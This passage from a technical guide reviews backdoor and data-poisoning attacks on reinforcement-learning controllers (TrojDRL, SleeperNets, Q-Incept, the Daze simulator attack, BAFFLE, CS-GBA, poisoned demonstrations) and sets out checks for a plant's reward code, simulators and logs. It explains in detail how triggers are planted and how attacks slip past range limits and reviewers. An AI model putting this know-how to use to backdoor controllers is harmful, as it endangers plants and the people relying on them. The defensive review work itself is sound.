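| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
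| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Computer-network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

In the network-defence task, a version of Q-Incept that did not rewrite actions succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, so rewriting them is essential to the attack.

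Breakout is the exception among the games because the player can often stand still for several steps without losing reward. If a wrong action reduces the total reward by less than the width of the reward range, even a fixed bonus within that range can make up for it. Slow thermal loops may be similar, since they can often tolerate a minute of poor control. Reward limits could therefore protect a cooling loop less well than they protected Frogger, but nobody has tested this.

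Highway merging was the hardest task to attack. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker can't punish the policy for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the run, which cuts off further rewards. These features give only limited protection, because an attacker who had accurately estimated the Q-values beforehand succeeded 93 percent of the time.

Plant rewards often include large penalties, which widen the normal range of rewards. If the simulated return water can reach 60 °C, the pump's reward can fall to −14. An attacker could then give half speed a reward of −14 in triggered steps, which gives that action a value of −4.875, while "off" keeps its value of 4. The limit would no longer stop even a fixed scheme like TrojDRL's. Limits that depend on the state work much better, and the tightest such limit is the correct reward.

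These success rates also depend on the attacker being able to add the trigger cleanly. In the network-defence and robot-car tasks, the trigger was an extra yes/no input with no other purpose, so a reviewer should ask what every input to a controller is for. Adding a trigger cleanly is harder on physical systems. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the attacker could alter only some of the inputs, and that an attack designed for this situation consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

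### Changing only the rewards

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, changed only the stored rewards during training, not the observations or actions. They used rare passive triggers, such as a hopping robot's head tilted by 3 to 4 degrees. The attacker first trains a normal policy, then specifies a target policy that copies it except in the trigger states. An optimiser searches for the smallest reward changes that make the target policy's action better than every alternative by a chosen margin.

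Because Q-values link each state to the ones that follow, the optimiser can spread small changes over many untriggered states. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the mean squared change to the reward in triggered states was 1.64, compared with 5.00 for a method that assigned only the highest and lowest rewards. Over all states, the difference was smaller, 1.58 against 1.99.

A small margin gave a weak backdoor in CartPole, and a large one generally cost the robots more of their clean performance. These are the best compromises, chosen after the fact:

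| Task | Loss of reward with the trigger | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 71% | 0.6% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 82% | 2% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 71% | 5% |

At other margins, the robots lost up to about 25 percent of their normal reward when the trigger was absent, and an acceptance test might well detect that loss. The attack is still a concern for plants because it works with a passive trigger and leaves no falsified observations in the training data.

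SpecDRL, from *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes observations and rewards after each run. It picks the most influential steps using future rewards and the error in the policy's value estimates. It then calculates reward changes that keep those estimates nearly consistent and limit the change in total return. A reviewer who only watches the training curve or the total reward per run is therefore unlikely to notice the attack.

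### What to check

The reviewer first lists every input the reward code uses. The pump's reward needs only the pump speed and the return temperature. If it also changes with outdoor temperature, the time or a step counter, someone should explain why. A simple test is to hold the two relevant inputs fixed, vary everything else and check that the reward stays the same. This would expose a trigger based on an irrelevant input, but it would miss a special case within a relevant one, such as return temperatures between 31.2 and 31.3 °C. Plotting the reward in fine steps over each relevant input could reveal such a case.

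A malicious term can also look sensible. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies several of these attacks to a mobile-phone network controller whose normal reward is the change in service quality. Its version of TrojDRL adds a bonus for the harmful action when the trigger is present, and can subtract a penalty for the same action when the trigger is absent. A reviewer who saw only the penalty could easily mistake it for a safety feature.

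Most of the attacks above change rewards after the reward code has calculated them, so reading that code isn't enough. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes one hidden in the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that holds recent steps. Every policy trained or fine-tuned with that library gets the backdoor, even if the user's reward code is clean.

The best check is therefore to recompute the rewards. A second programmer writes the reward function again from the specification and applies it to the logged states and actions. The results should match the rewards used in training to within rounding error. If training rescales rewards, the second programmer compares the unscaled values and checks the rescaling separately.

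Spot checks are a poor substitute because so few steps are altered. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered step, a random sample needs about 12,000 steps at TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025 percent, 100,000 at BadRL's 0.003 percent and 500,000 at the 0.0006 percent that SleeperNets reached. Recomputing a formula as simple as the pump's takes little enough compute to do for every step.

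The source of the logs matters too. Some training algorithms, including PPO, discard each batch of data after using it, so the buyer must ask for full logging before training starts. Other algorithms keep a store of past steps, but the stored rewards may differ from those used in training. Rathbun and colleagues attacked one such algorithm by altering the data only after the algorithm had drawn it from the store. Their attack, Q-Incept, still succeeded 93 percent of the time in Q\*bert, and the stored rewards would have looked clean. For each reward, a reviewer should therefore compare the recomputed value, the stored value and the value the learning algorithm received.

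Q-Incept can also partly defeat recomputation if the log contains the rewritten actions. For a pump that the log wrongly shows as off, the formula gives 1 − 0³ = 1, which is the reward the attacker stored. Other changes would still show up, because in most tasks the attack rewrites the action in only about half of the steps it poisons, and it also adjusts the reward one step earlier. To catch the rewritten actions, the simulator should keep its own record of the commands it received, where the training software can't change it. Checking the log against the physics can also help, since a pump that was really off couldn't have produced normal flow a minute later.

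Range limits are still worth enforcing, but the software should log and report an out-of-range reward before clipping it. Otherwise, clipping may weaken the attack but also destroy the evidence of it.

None of these studies tested recomputation as a defence. In the table, the range results for TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept come from experiments, and the other entries are inferences from how each attack works.

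| Attack | What the attacker changes | Range limit | Recomputation from independent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations, rewards, sometimes actions | Often stops it, but not in Breakout | Should catch it |
| BadRL | Observations, rewards, sometimes actions | Should catch its penalties if normal rewards are never negative | Should catch it |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards | Often stops it, but not in Breakout | Should catch it |
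| Q-Incept | Observations, actions and rewards | Doesn't stop it | Should catch it, if the logs include the real commands |
| Reward-only attack by Zhang and colleagues | Rewards | Unknown, probably weak | Should catch it, if the tolerance is tight |
| SpecDRL | Observations and rewards | Unknown | Should catch it |

Recomputing the rewards requires a trustworthy specification and an accurate record. If the specification rewards the wrong thing, the two calculations will still agree. If a vendor trains the controller and also supplies the only logs, the vendor can make the calculations match. A fixed set of historical data may have no independent record of the original rewards. The simulator attack Daze would pass every check in this section because it never alters the rewards.

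## Reviewing the simulator or digital twin

Training also depends on what the simulator returns after each command. If someone has tampered with the simulator, good commands can produce bad results during training even though the reward code is correct. The same applies to digital twins. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) surveyed 22 studies that used twins for AI and found reinforcement learning especially common. In 19 of the 22 studies, the twin both collected live data from the physical system and controlled it.

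### How Daze works

Popular robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the user's own code calculates the reward. A malicious simulator developer may therefore know neither the task nor the reward. Daze, the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, works without this knowledge by relying on the fact that random actions do badly in almost every control task.

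Suppose the developer of the cooling-loop simulator wants the pump to stop whenever a certain trigger appears. During training, the simulator adds the trigger to a small random share of the readings it returns. If the policy then commands "off", the simulator doesn't carry out the command. It returns the same readings without the trigger, and the policy chooses again.

If the policy commands anything else, the simulator substitutes a random speed, and may keep doing so for several steps regardless of what the policy commands. Rathbun and colleagues call the policy "dazed" during these steps, and a second marker in the readings shows when it is dazed. The policy stays dazed longer the further its command was from the target, so a policy with continuous outputs can learn which way to adjust its command.

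In the earlier pump example, half speed was worth 10 and "off" was worth 4. Suppose full speed is worth 9. In the tampered simulator, "off" lets the policy go straight back to choosing half speed, so it is worth about 10. Any other command leads to random speeds, and even one random step is worth only (4 + 10 + 9) / 3, or about 7.7.

The policy learns that "off" is harmless when the trigger is present, because the simulator doesn't reproduce the effect of "off", which in the real plant is to stop the pump.

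### The two theorems

The proofs compare a policy with random choice. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state s,

V(π, s) > the average of Q(π, s, a) over random actions a

so that following the policy beats taking one random action first. They assume that for any policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy is worth strictly more in every state. Two results follow:

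- A policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator takes the target action in every triggered state.
- Such a policy is also optimal in the untampered task.

A policy that always takes the target action when the trigger appears is never dazed, so it can earn as much reward as the best policy in an unmodified simulator. If a policy sometimes ignores the trigger, it spends time acting at random, which can't be optimal under the assumption.

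Both theorems describe optimal policies, which real training only approximates. Like the SleeperNets proof, they don't cover passive triggers. The assumption can also fail, for example if a low-flow limiter overrides every pump command for a while, making all commands equally good. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work if the spell of random actions can lead to a state where random actions do harm. In a slow thermal loop, a few minutes of random speeds might do so little harm that the spell would have to be much longer, but nobody has tried this.

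The working version of the attack also differs slightly from the one in the proofs, where the plant moves on normally after the policy obeys. In the working version, obeying uses up a training step in which nothing moves, but the user's reward code still scores that step. If the pump's reward uses the commanded speed, "off" earns the full reward of 1 for a minute that was never simulated. If the target action were full speed, obeying would earn 0 for that step, a small loss of reward.

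### What the experiments found

The table shows results for policies trained using PPO, with the trigger in 1 percent of training steps. The figures after ± are standard deviations. For the reaching arm, a return closer to zero is better.

| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Clean return with Daze | Return of unpoisoned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 ± 100 | 1,736 ± 95 |
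| Hopping robot | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 ± 345 | 2,085 ± 287 |
| Reaching arm | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0% | −5.1 ± 0.7 | −5.4 ± 1.5 |
| Wheeled robot at a crossing | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 ± 14 | 238 ± 2 |
| Robot carrying a ball | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 ± 89 | 441 ± 19 |

The table is good evidence that Daze works, but its poor results for the two reward-based attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, are weaker evidence that such attacks fail. Both were designed for discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous commands themselves. They acknowledge that a better adaptation might do better.

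Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in clean performance on the first three tasks, but it fell by 6 percent on the running robot task. It also fell by 5 and 11 percent on the two custom robot tasks. With five training runs per method, these three drops are between 1.2 and 1.8 times their standard errors, which is compatible with no real loss but also with a loss of 10 percent or more.

Results at the crossing also varied nearly seven times as much between backdoored runs as between clean ones, so some backdoored policies must have been noticeably worse. But a buyer who trains several policies and keeps the best would probably discard those.

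Daze worked even better with TD3, another common training algorithm, succeeding at least 99.5 percent of the time on the first three tasks. The TD3 results list the same unpoisoned return for the hopping robot as the PPO results, probably because of a copying error, so that figure can't be used to judge clean performance under TD3.

The length of the random spell mattered more than how often the trigger appeared. On the hopping robot, the longest spells tested gave 95 percent success with the trigger in 0.25 percent of steps. The shortest spells never exceeded about 40 percent, even with the trigger in 2 percent of steps.

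### From a flag to a physical trigger

On the first three tasks, the trigger was a flag, an extra number added to the end of the state. This works well for comparing attacks because the policy can't confuse the flag with anything else. But a plant's interface may have no spare input for the flag, and someone would have to set it in the live system. These results therefore don't show how well Daze would work with a trigger made from ordinary temperatures and flows.

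The two custom tasks are more realistic. Both robots steered using a depth camera, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in the camera's view. The simulator varied the object's position and size during training. For the physical test, the researchers cut a plus shape out of foam and hung it from the ceiling.

Rathbun and colleagues label these two tasks "real world", but they measured the table's success rates in simulation. The hardware evidence is videos and plots of each robot's speeds from two runs of each task. It shows that the backdoor can survive the move to a real machine, but not how often it does.

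The TurtleBot3 experiment in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* suggests that the move can be difficult. The robot used a camera and a laser range scanner, and the attacker could alter only the camera image. In tests on PPO policies with 5 percent of training steps poisoned, SleeperNets succeeded 21 percent of the time, TrojDRL 35 percent and BadRL 57 percent, far below their best results in games. The attack designed for this robot reached 84 percent.

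The robots in the Daze tests had only a depth camera, so no other sensor could weaken the trigger's effect. A plant controller with dozens of inputs is more like the TurtleBot3. An outsider who can falsify one reading would probably succeed less often than the attacks in the Daze tests did, unless the training accounted for variation in the other readings.

### Hiding among deliberate faults

Simulators are never exact, so developers often vary friction, add sensor noise and disturb commands during training to help the policy cope with the real machine. This practice, called domain randomisation, also makes an attacker's changes easier to hide. Rathbun and colleagues note that their real depth camera sometimes returned zeros for part of an image when it faced a bright object. A developer could present both the trigger and the dazed marker as simulated sensor faults of this kind.

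A reasonable simulator of the cooling loop might include a pump that doesn't respond to commands for five minutes, because real pumps sometimes fail this way. A reviewer who finds such an episode in the logs therefore has little evidence of a backdoor. Training may also run in thousands of parallel copies of the simulator, so nobody will manually review more than a few episodes.

A real fault, however, usually doesn't depend on whether the controller has just chosen the command the attacker wants. The reviewer can start the simulator many times from the same state with the same readings, vary only the command, and count the faults that follow. If "off" is always followed by normal operation and other speeds are often followed by a fault, the difference needs a physical explanation. There may be one, since some real faults do depend on the command. A pump may trip more often at full speed,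 for example. The test also works only from states in which the trigger is present. The reviewer doesn't know which those are, so the best starting points are the moments just before faults in the training logs.

A buyer can avoid much of this by asking for a simulator with no randomness and adding noise and faults in their own code. The same state and command must then always give the same result, and any difference needs investigating. An attacker could still make the trigger depend on a fixed calculation instead of chance, and repeating the same state and command would not reveal it.

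### Poisoning by another agent

A program running inside a simulator can poison a policy even if the simulator itself has not been tampered with. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied the case where developers download a trained agent for their own policy to practise against. The malicious agent makes only legal moves and never tampers with the other policy's observations or rewards.

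In the games tested, the agent normally plays to win. Occasionally it gives the trigger by staying still for four steps, and watches what the other player does. If that player responds with the target actions, such as also staying still for four steps, the agent starts losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist. The other player's reward rises through the normal rules of the game, so recomputing it would show nothing wrong.

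The headline success rate of over 90 percent comes from the attack's best case, Boxing with a policy that has memory. At the same setting, success ranged from 31 to 91 percent across three games, two algorithms and two network types, and policies with memory were consistently more vulnerable. In the best case, triggers that took up 30 percent of the steps cut the victim's average return from 82.6 to 13.1.

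In this setting, the 3 percent that Liu and colleagues describe as data corruption is the probability of starting a trigger. Their algorithm appears to apply that probability at every step of normal play, and each trigger lasts four steps, so the affected share of the training data is probably well above 3 percent.

The attack is also less stealthy than the paper suggests. In Pong, one type of policy poisoned at the 3 percent setting scored 15.3 without the trigger, compared with 18.9 after clean training. In a pushing game with continuous actions, the return without the trigger fell from −24.4 to −42.7. Liu and colleagues report no noticeable change in the usual training statistics, but their comparison across games used a 1 percent setting. Even at that setting, the average length of a game of Surround rose from 1,241 to 1,837 steps.

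Few plant simulators contain an opponent, but many contain other controllers. The cooling-loop simulator might include a fan controller from the cooling tower's maker. Liu and colleagues tested a cooperative version of the attack, in which the malicious agent punishes its teammate for not taking the target actions. This version succeeded 42 percent of the time. A malicious fan controller could similarly hold the fan steady for a few minutes and then let the water warm up unless the pump stops.

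A reviewer should list every learned or third-party component in the simulator and replace each with a simple in-house version for at least one training run. The malicious agent has to track its rewards and switch between behaviours, which requires some program code around the neural network. Finding such code is a reason to reject a component that should only map readings to commands.

### Checking that commands reach the equipment

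Rathbun and colleagues didn't test any defence against Daze, so the checks that follow are inferences from how the attack works.

Daze changes which commands reach the simulated physics, but not the physics itself. The simulator does not execute any command that the policy gives in response to a triggered reading, even if it is the target action. If the trigger appears in 1 percent of steps, a random sample of 300 steps has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such command. As with rewards, it is better to check every step, comparing the command the policy gave with the one the simulator executed.

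The reviewer needs to record commands outside the simulator, as they leave the policy. These should be compared with the physical results, because a tampered simulator could also falsify its log of the commands it carried out. If the policy commanded half speed but the flow matches full speed, something replaced the command. If it commanded "off" but the next readings show the same flow as before, the simulator may have skipped the step.

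The reviewer can also check for skipped physics steps by comparing the number of physics steps with the number of policy steps. In a run of 2 million policy steps with the trigger in 1 percent of them, the physics count would be up to 20,000 lower. Skipped steps can leave consecutive readings that are identical to the last decimal place except for one or two values. A plant at steady state can produce such repeats without tampering, so the repeats to examine are those that follow a large change in command.

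Ramp limits, communication delays and simulated faults also create mismatches, and the reviewer has to account for each. The check would miss an attack that carried out every command but penalized the policy in another way, such as a sudden rise in heat load. The malicious fan controller would pass the check for the same reason.

### Replaying runs in a second simulator

A reviewer can use a second simulator, written by a different team, to check whether each recorded result was plausible. The reviewer sets it to a recorded state, gives it the recorded command and compares its next state with the recorded one. The reviewer resets it to the recorded state at every step because small differences between even two untampered simulators grow over a long run.

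Variables that respond quickly are the most useful. Suppose the cooling loop holds 100 cubic metres of water and a wrong pump speed leaves 1,000 kW of heat unremoved. After one minute, the water is only about 0.14 °C warmer, and two simulators that nobody has tampered with could easily differ by that much. The wrong speed would show up at once in the flow and the pump's power draw.

The reviewer should replay the actual training runs rather than run a fresh set of tests, because a tampered simulator could behave properly until training is well under way. Checking a digital twin against the plant's historical data isn't enough either, because the twin's physics may match the plant perfectly while the tampering is in the layer that passes commands during training.

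Replay needs the simulator's full internal state, which the policy's readings may not include. It will also miss tampering that is smaller than the normal disagreement between the two simulators, and any fault in a code library or parameter file that they share. A second simulator can also provide clean data. Rathbun and colleagues point out that some published defences need such data, which a buyer with only the tampered simulator doesn't have.

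### Balances and learned twins

Mass and energy balances can miss a Daze attack. The dazed steps pass because a randomly chosen pump speed still moves water and heat according to the laws of physics. The triggered readings may fail the heat balance described earlier, because the simulator alters them without changing the underlying plant state, but a trigger in a separate flag or in a consistent set of readings would pass.

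Balance checks matter more for a twin that learns from plant data, because its physics can be wrong. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) describes a loop in which recorded runs of the real system update the twin, which then evaluates candidate policies. Anyone who can alter those records can influence the policy without changing the simulator's code.

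*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a mass-balance check on a learned twin of SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The check compares the change in a tank's volume with the flow through its inlet valve and outlet pump. An attacker who could alter 10 percent of the retraining data succeeded 78.5 percent of the time without this defence and 12.1 percent with it. The alarm limit was 0.35 cubic metres an hour, about 14 percent of the normal inflow, so the check would miss smaller errors. It would also miss false records in which the level and the flows agree.

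A twin can also mislead a controller even if it predicts well on average. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, searched for a false model that stays close to the true one but makes bad actions look good. They then altered a small share of the fine-tuning data to push the learned simulator towards that false model. The attack caused large performance losses on simulated control tasks, and the error checks and robust training method they tried didn't prevent those losses.

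In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's design and weights and aimed for poor performance in general rather than in response to a trigger. The result still shows that a low average prediction error is not enough to accept a twin. The reviewer should also check the twin's prediction errors for the states and commands that the finished policy favours, where a misleading model would do the most damage.

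### Unexplained channels

As in the reward review, a reviewer can ask what every input is for. Each value should correspond to a named instrument or a documented calculation in the plant. This check would have exposed the artificial flag in the first three Daze tasks. In a plant interface, such a flag is most likely to be in a spare input, data-quality code or communication status bit, which nobody expects to affect pump speed.

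The reviewer can count how often each channel takes each value and look closely at any channel that almost always has the same value. If the policy doesn't need a channel, the buyer should remove it before training. A simulator may return temperatures to ten decimal places, but real sensors have limited resolution. Rounding each reading to what the real sensor can report removes any signal hidden in the extra digits.

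This check can't find a trigger made from ordinary readings or from an object in a camera image. It can also falsely reassure reviewers when a channel has a sensible name, since a real "sensor fault" bit would make a convenient trigger.

### Reading the source

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators because people can inspect the code, although they say inspection isn't infallible. Reviewers should start with the code between the policy's command and the physics engine. Daze has to compare the command with a target, replace it under some conditions and count down the remaining random steps. Each operation has legitimate uses in ramp limits and fault models, but code that combines all three needs a good explanation.

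Reviewers should check the randomisation code just as carefully. For every simulated fault, they should be able to say which real fault it represents, how often it occurs and what it depends on. They should first examine any fault whose start or length depends on the policy's latest command.

Many commercial plant simulators arrive as compiled programs, so the buyer may have to arrange a supervised review of the source code at the vendor's office. The program that ran during training may still differ from the source the reviewer read. A learned twin has even less code to read, because it stores the plant's behaviour in numerical weights. For these products, reviewers have to rely mostly on comparing commands with physical results and on replay in a second simulator.

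## Vetting logged plant data and demonstrations

When a policy is trained by offline reinforcement learning or imitation learning, a reviewer must examine the stored records because there is no simulator to check. Anyone who can alter enough of those records can plant a backdoor without touching the training software or the finished model.

### From the sensor to the training set

For the fictional pump, each training record holds the five readings, the pump speed, a reward, and the five readings a minute later. The readings pass from the sensors through a local controller and a data logger to the historian. Many historians compress data by storing a new value only when a reading changes by more than a set tolerance. An engineer then exports the values, fills the gaps by interpolation, converts everything to one-minute steps and removes data from faults and shutdowns. Finally, someone calculates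 the reward, which the plant doesn't measure.

| Stage | Who could alter records | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and logger | Instrument technicians, firmware suppliers, intruders | Falsify readings from then on, on the channels that pass through the device |
| Historian | Administrators, or anyone with their password | Rewrite past values, or widen the compression tolerance so that short events vanish |
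| Export and merging | Engineers, contractors | Add, drop or shift rows |
| Cleaning and labelling | Data contractors, vendor | Mark odd periods as normal, or remove normal ones |
| Reward calculation | Vendor, author of the training code | Give bad commands high rewards |

Attack data can also end up in an archive of "normal" operation by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, name missing labels, misaligned event times and carelessly merged exports as possible causes.

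Labels may need to be checked most carefully. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection* (2026) reports that false labels caused serious errors in judging steel defects with less than 12 percent of the training data compromised. Altering the images had little effect, even when more than half the samples in a class were altered. The recorded command is the closest equivalent to a label in a control log, because the policy learns to output it.

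### Why crude poisoning often fails

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some pump records, changes the command to "off" and raises the reward. An ordinary learning algorithm would conclude that "off" pays well. Offline algorithms are more cautious about actions that are rare in the log. One of the best known, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty to its training loss:

α × (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged action))

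The sum runs over all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the logged action has the highest value. In the earlier pump example, half speed was worth 10, full speed 9 and "off" 4. If the operators chose half speed, the bracket is about 0.3. If poisoning raised the value of "off" to 10.5, the bracket would grow to about 1.1, and training would push that value back down. Two other algorithms have a similar effect. BCQ considers only actions that resemble the logged ones, and IQL avoids estimating values for actions that the log doesn't contain.

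This caution can fail because poisoned records are part of the log. With enough of them, "off" is no longer rare in the triggered state. An attacker can also choose a harmful command close to one the operators used.

A learner without such caution has no protection. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that estimates the plant's behaviour and the average reward for each state and action, then calculates the best policy. Their attacker knows the algorithm and changes only the logged rewards. They proved that, if the states and actions are finite and each pair is recorded at least once, the attacker can make the learner calculate any chosen policy as the best. Finding the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can solve it exactly.

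They also showed that no single reward has to change by more than ½(1 + γ)Δ, where Δ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, plus a safety margin. If the pump's largest gap is 6 and the margin is 0.5, the limit is just under 6.5 with γ close to 1. Because the learner averages rewards, rare states take less total change to poison. An action that appears once in a state needs one edit, while an action that appears 1,000 times needs a total change 1,000 times as large.

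Ma and colleagues didn't use triggers, and their target policy could be bad in every state. But the same mathematics applies to a target policy that is bad only in a few trigger states, like the one Zhang and colleagues used. In their 2019 paper, Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear-quadratic regulator, a conventional type of controller.

### BAFFLE and CS-GBA

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attacks modern offline algorithms by changing only the data. It first trains a bad policy on the same log by minimising the reward. Then, in 10 percent of the records, it adds a trigger, replaces the command with the bad policy's output, and sets the reward to a value higher than 75 percent of those in the log. On simulated robots, the trigger was three velocity readings set to their median values.

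They tested nine algorithms on three walking or hopping robots and a lane-keeping car. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies performed 3.4 percent worse on average. A single trigger lasting 20 steps cut performance by 63, 54 and 65 percent on the robots and 47 percent on the car. Every algorithm was affected, and the one with the smallest average loss, 44 percent, had barely learned some of the tasks. CQL had the next smallest loss, 49.5 percent, so its conservative value estimates may have helped a little.

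*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) halves the share of poisoned records to 5 percent. It poisons the records with the largest temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value a model predicts and the value implied by what happened next, because those records shift the learner's estimates most. The trigger sets one reading to its 95th percentile and leaves the readings that normally move with it unchanged. The attack also moves the logged command a few small steps in the direction that lowers its estimated value.

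The table shows average returns in their tests, with the trigger appearing at regular intervals.

| Task and algorithm | BAFFLE, no trigger | BAFFLE, every 10 steps | CS-GBA, no trigger | CS-GBA, every 10 steps | CS-GBA, every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, CQL | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,430 | 452 | 3,176 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 1,227 | 511 | 1,429 | 141 | 1,061 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | 2,052 | 1,081 | 2,035 | 372 | 1,518 |
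| HalfCheetah, CQL | 4,695 | 2,944 | 4,726 | 2,873 | 4,266 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 4,641 | 3,367 | 4,672 | 2,395 | 3,826 |
| HalfCheetah, BCQ | 4,591 | 3,569 | 4,607 | 3,288 | 4,272 |
| Hopper, CQL | 951 | 29 | 1,941 | 33 | 1,930 |
| Hopper, IQL | 1,006 | 37 | 1,057 | 35 | 997 |
| Hopper, BCQ | 2,157 | 2,043 | 2,174 | 1,139 | 2,060 |

CS-GBA does more damage with less poisoned data, but only if the trigger appears often. When it appeared at one step in 50, six of the nine policies lost less than 10 percent of their return. The damage also depends on which records are poisoned. With 5 percent of records chosen at random, the walking robot trained with CQL still scored 2,972 under the most frequent trigger, compared with 452 when CS-GBA chose the records.

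Poisoning more of the data can make an attack easier to detect. When Zhao and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 5 to 10 percent, the return without the trigger fell from 3,430 to 2,382 on the walking robot and from 1,941 to 937 on the hopping robot. An acceptance test should catch either drop.

Zhao and colleagues do not report testing a clean policy with the same false reading, so some of the damage could come from the reading itself rather than a backdoor. Gong and colleagues did test clean policies with their triggers and found only minor effects.

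### Sequence models

BAFFLE works less well on the sequence models that Dai and colleagues studied, which learn to reproduce logged actions. Across six tasks and three types of model, it produced a specified target action 37 percent of the time, although its designers had meant it to cause general damage rather than trigger one action. TrojanTO succeeded 72 percent of the time on average and kept 91 percent of clean performance. Its success rate ranged from about 30 percent on one navigation task to 100 percent on HalfCheetah.

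TrojanTO uses only 0.3 percent of trajectories (recorded runs), but this figure isn't comparable with the 5 and 10 percent above because the attacker uses those runs to edit a model that has already been trained. Vetting the plant's own log would therefore never reveal them. The risk arises when a buyer starts from someone else's pretrained model.

A single appearance of the trigger could also make the model repeat the target action for the next 15 steps. Random errors of up to 10 percent in the trigger's values lowered its success rate from 98 to 78 percent on the walking robot and left it at 100 percent on HalfCheetah.

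### Poisoned demonstrations

Imitation learning ignores rewards, so recomputing them offers no protection. An attacker only has to make the log show a bad command whenever the trigger is present.

Gong and colleagues included plain imitation among their nine algorithms, and their measurements for continuous commands are the fullest. The effect was clearest for the hopping robot, which scored 3,544 without the trigger, close to the best clean policy's 3,559, and 699 after a 20-step trigger. Scores on the other tasks fell by 36 to 76 percent, but the walking robot had copied its demonstrations poorly to begin with.

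An attacker can poison a log without changing any of its commands. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small red square to images in a car-racing log, but only to some of those where the driver was already accelerating. The policy learned to associate the square with the accelerator. With 2.31 percent of the log altered, it accelerated in 96 percent of images with the square, against a baseline of 31 percent. Its normal score was 839, compared with 841 for a clean policy.

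The harm depended on when the square appeared. Showing it at 100 random moments lowered the score only from 833 to 795. Showing it at 100 moments when the policy had near-total confidence in some other action lowered the score to −4,732. The game has only five actions, so the success rates may not carry over to continuous pump speeds.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the newest work, needed fewer altered demonstrations. It replaced five of 500 to plant a backdoor in a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers recorded the five by running the simulated robot, and checked that replaying the actions gave the same result. Such records obey the laws of physics and would pass a balance check.

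The trigger doesn't have to be visible either. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the starting position of a robot arm's six joints as the trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses a similar trigger but feeds the policy the same false joint position at every step, wherever the arm is. In a plant, a reading that stays fixed while the equipment moves should be easy to spot.

An operator who knows that the company will train a policy on the plant's logs could handle one unusual condition badly each time it occurs. This is the most worrying form of data poisoning for a plant because every reading and command in the logs would be genuine.

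### How much is 5 percent?

In a year of one-minute data, CS-GBA's 5 percent would be 26,280 rows, or about 18 days. BAFFLE's 10 percent would be about 36 days, the racing log's 2.31 percent about eight, and 1 percent under four. These figures may be too low if the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. The logs for the simulated walking robot held a million records, so 5 percent was 50,000, which would be 35 days of plant data at one record a minute.

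A historian administrator could rewrite 26,280 rows with one script, and only an audit trail or a backup outside the administrator's control would expose the change. A vendor could tamper with the data even more easily, because it receives an export and returns a cleaned data set, and cleaning can explain thousands of changes. A buyer who never compares the two versions would probably not notice the tampering.

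A compromised logger is less useful to an attacker. It can't rewrite old data or set rewards, and it can alter only the channels that pass through it. To alter 5 percent of a year's data, it would have to falsify one minute in every 20 all year, or about 18 days in a row. If its readings also go to the control room, operators might notice the false ones. It also couldn't carry out CS-GBA as published, because the attacker needs the whole log to choose which records to alter.

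### Evidence from water systems

Researchers have also poisoned industrial data, but their targets were anomaly detectors, which raise an alarm when readings look wrong and don't issue commands. These studies therefore don't show that poisoned data can backdoor a plant controller. They still matter because a buyer might use a detector to screen a controller's training data.

Using data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed, Ozbek and colleagues mixed readings from real attacks into the "normal" training data of 11 detectors. They measured each detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Adding 1 percent attack readings (about 2,800 rows, or 46 minutes of data at one reading a second) cut the scores of four of the best detectors from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44.

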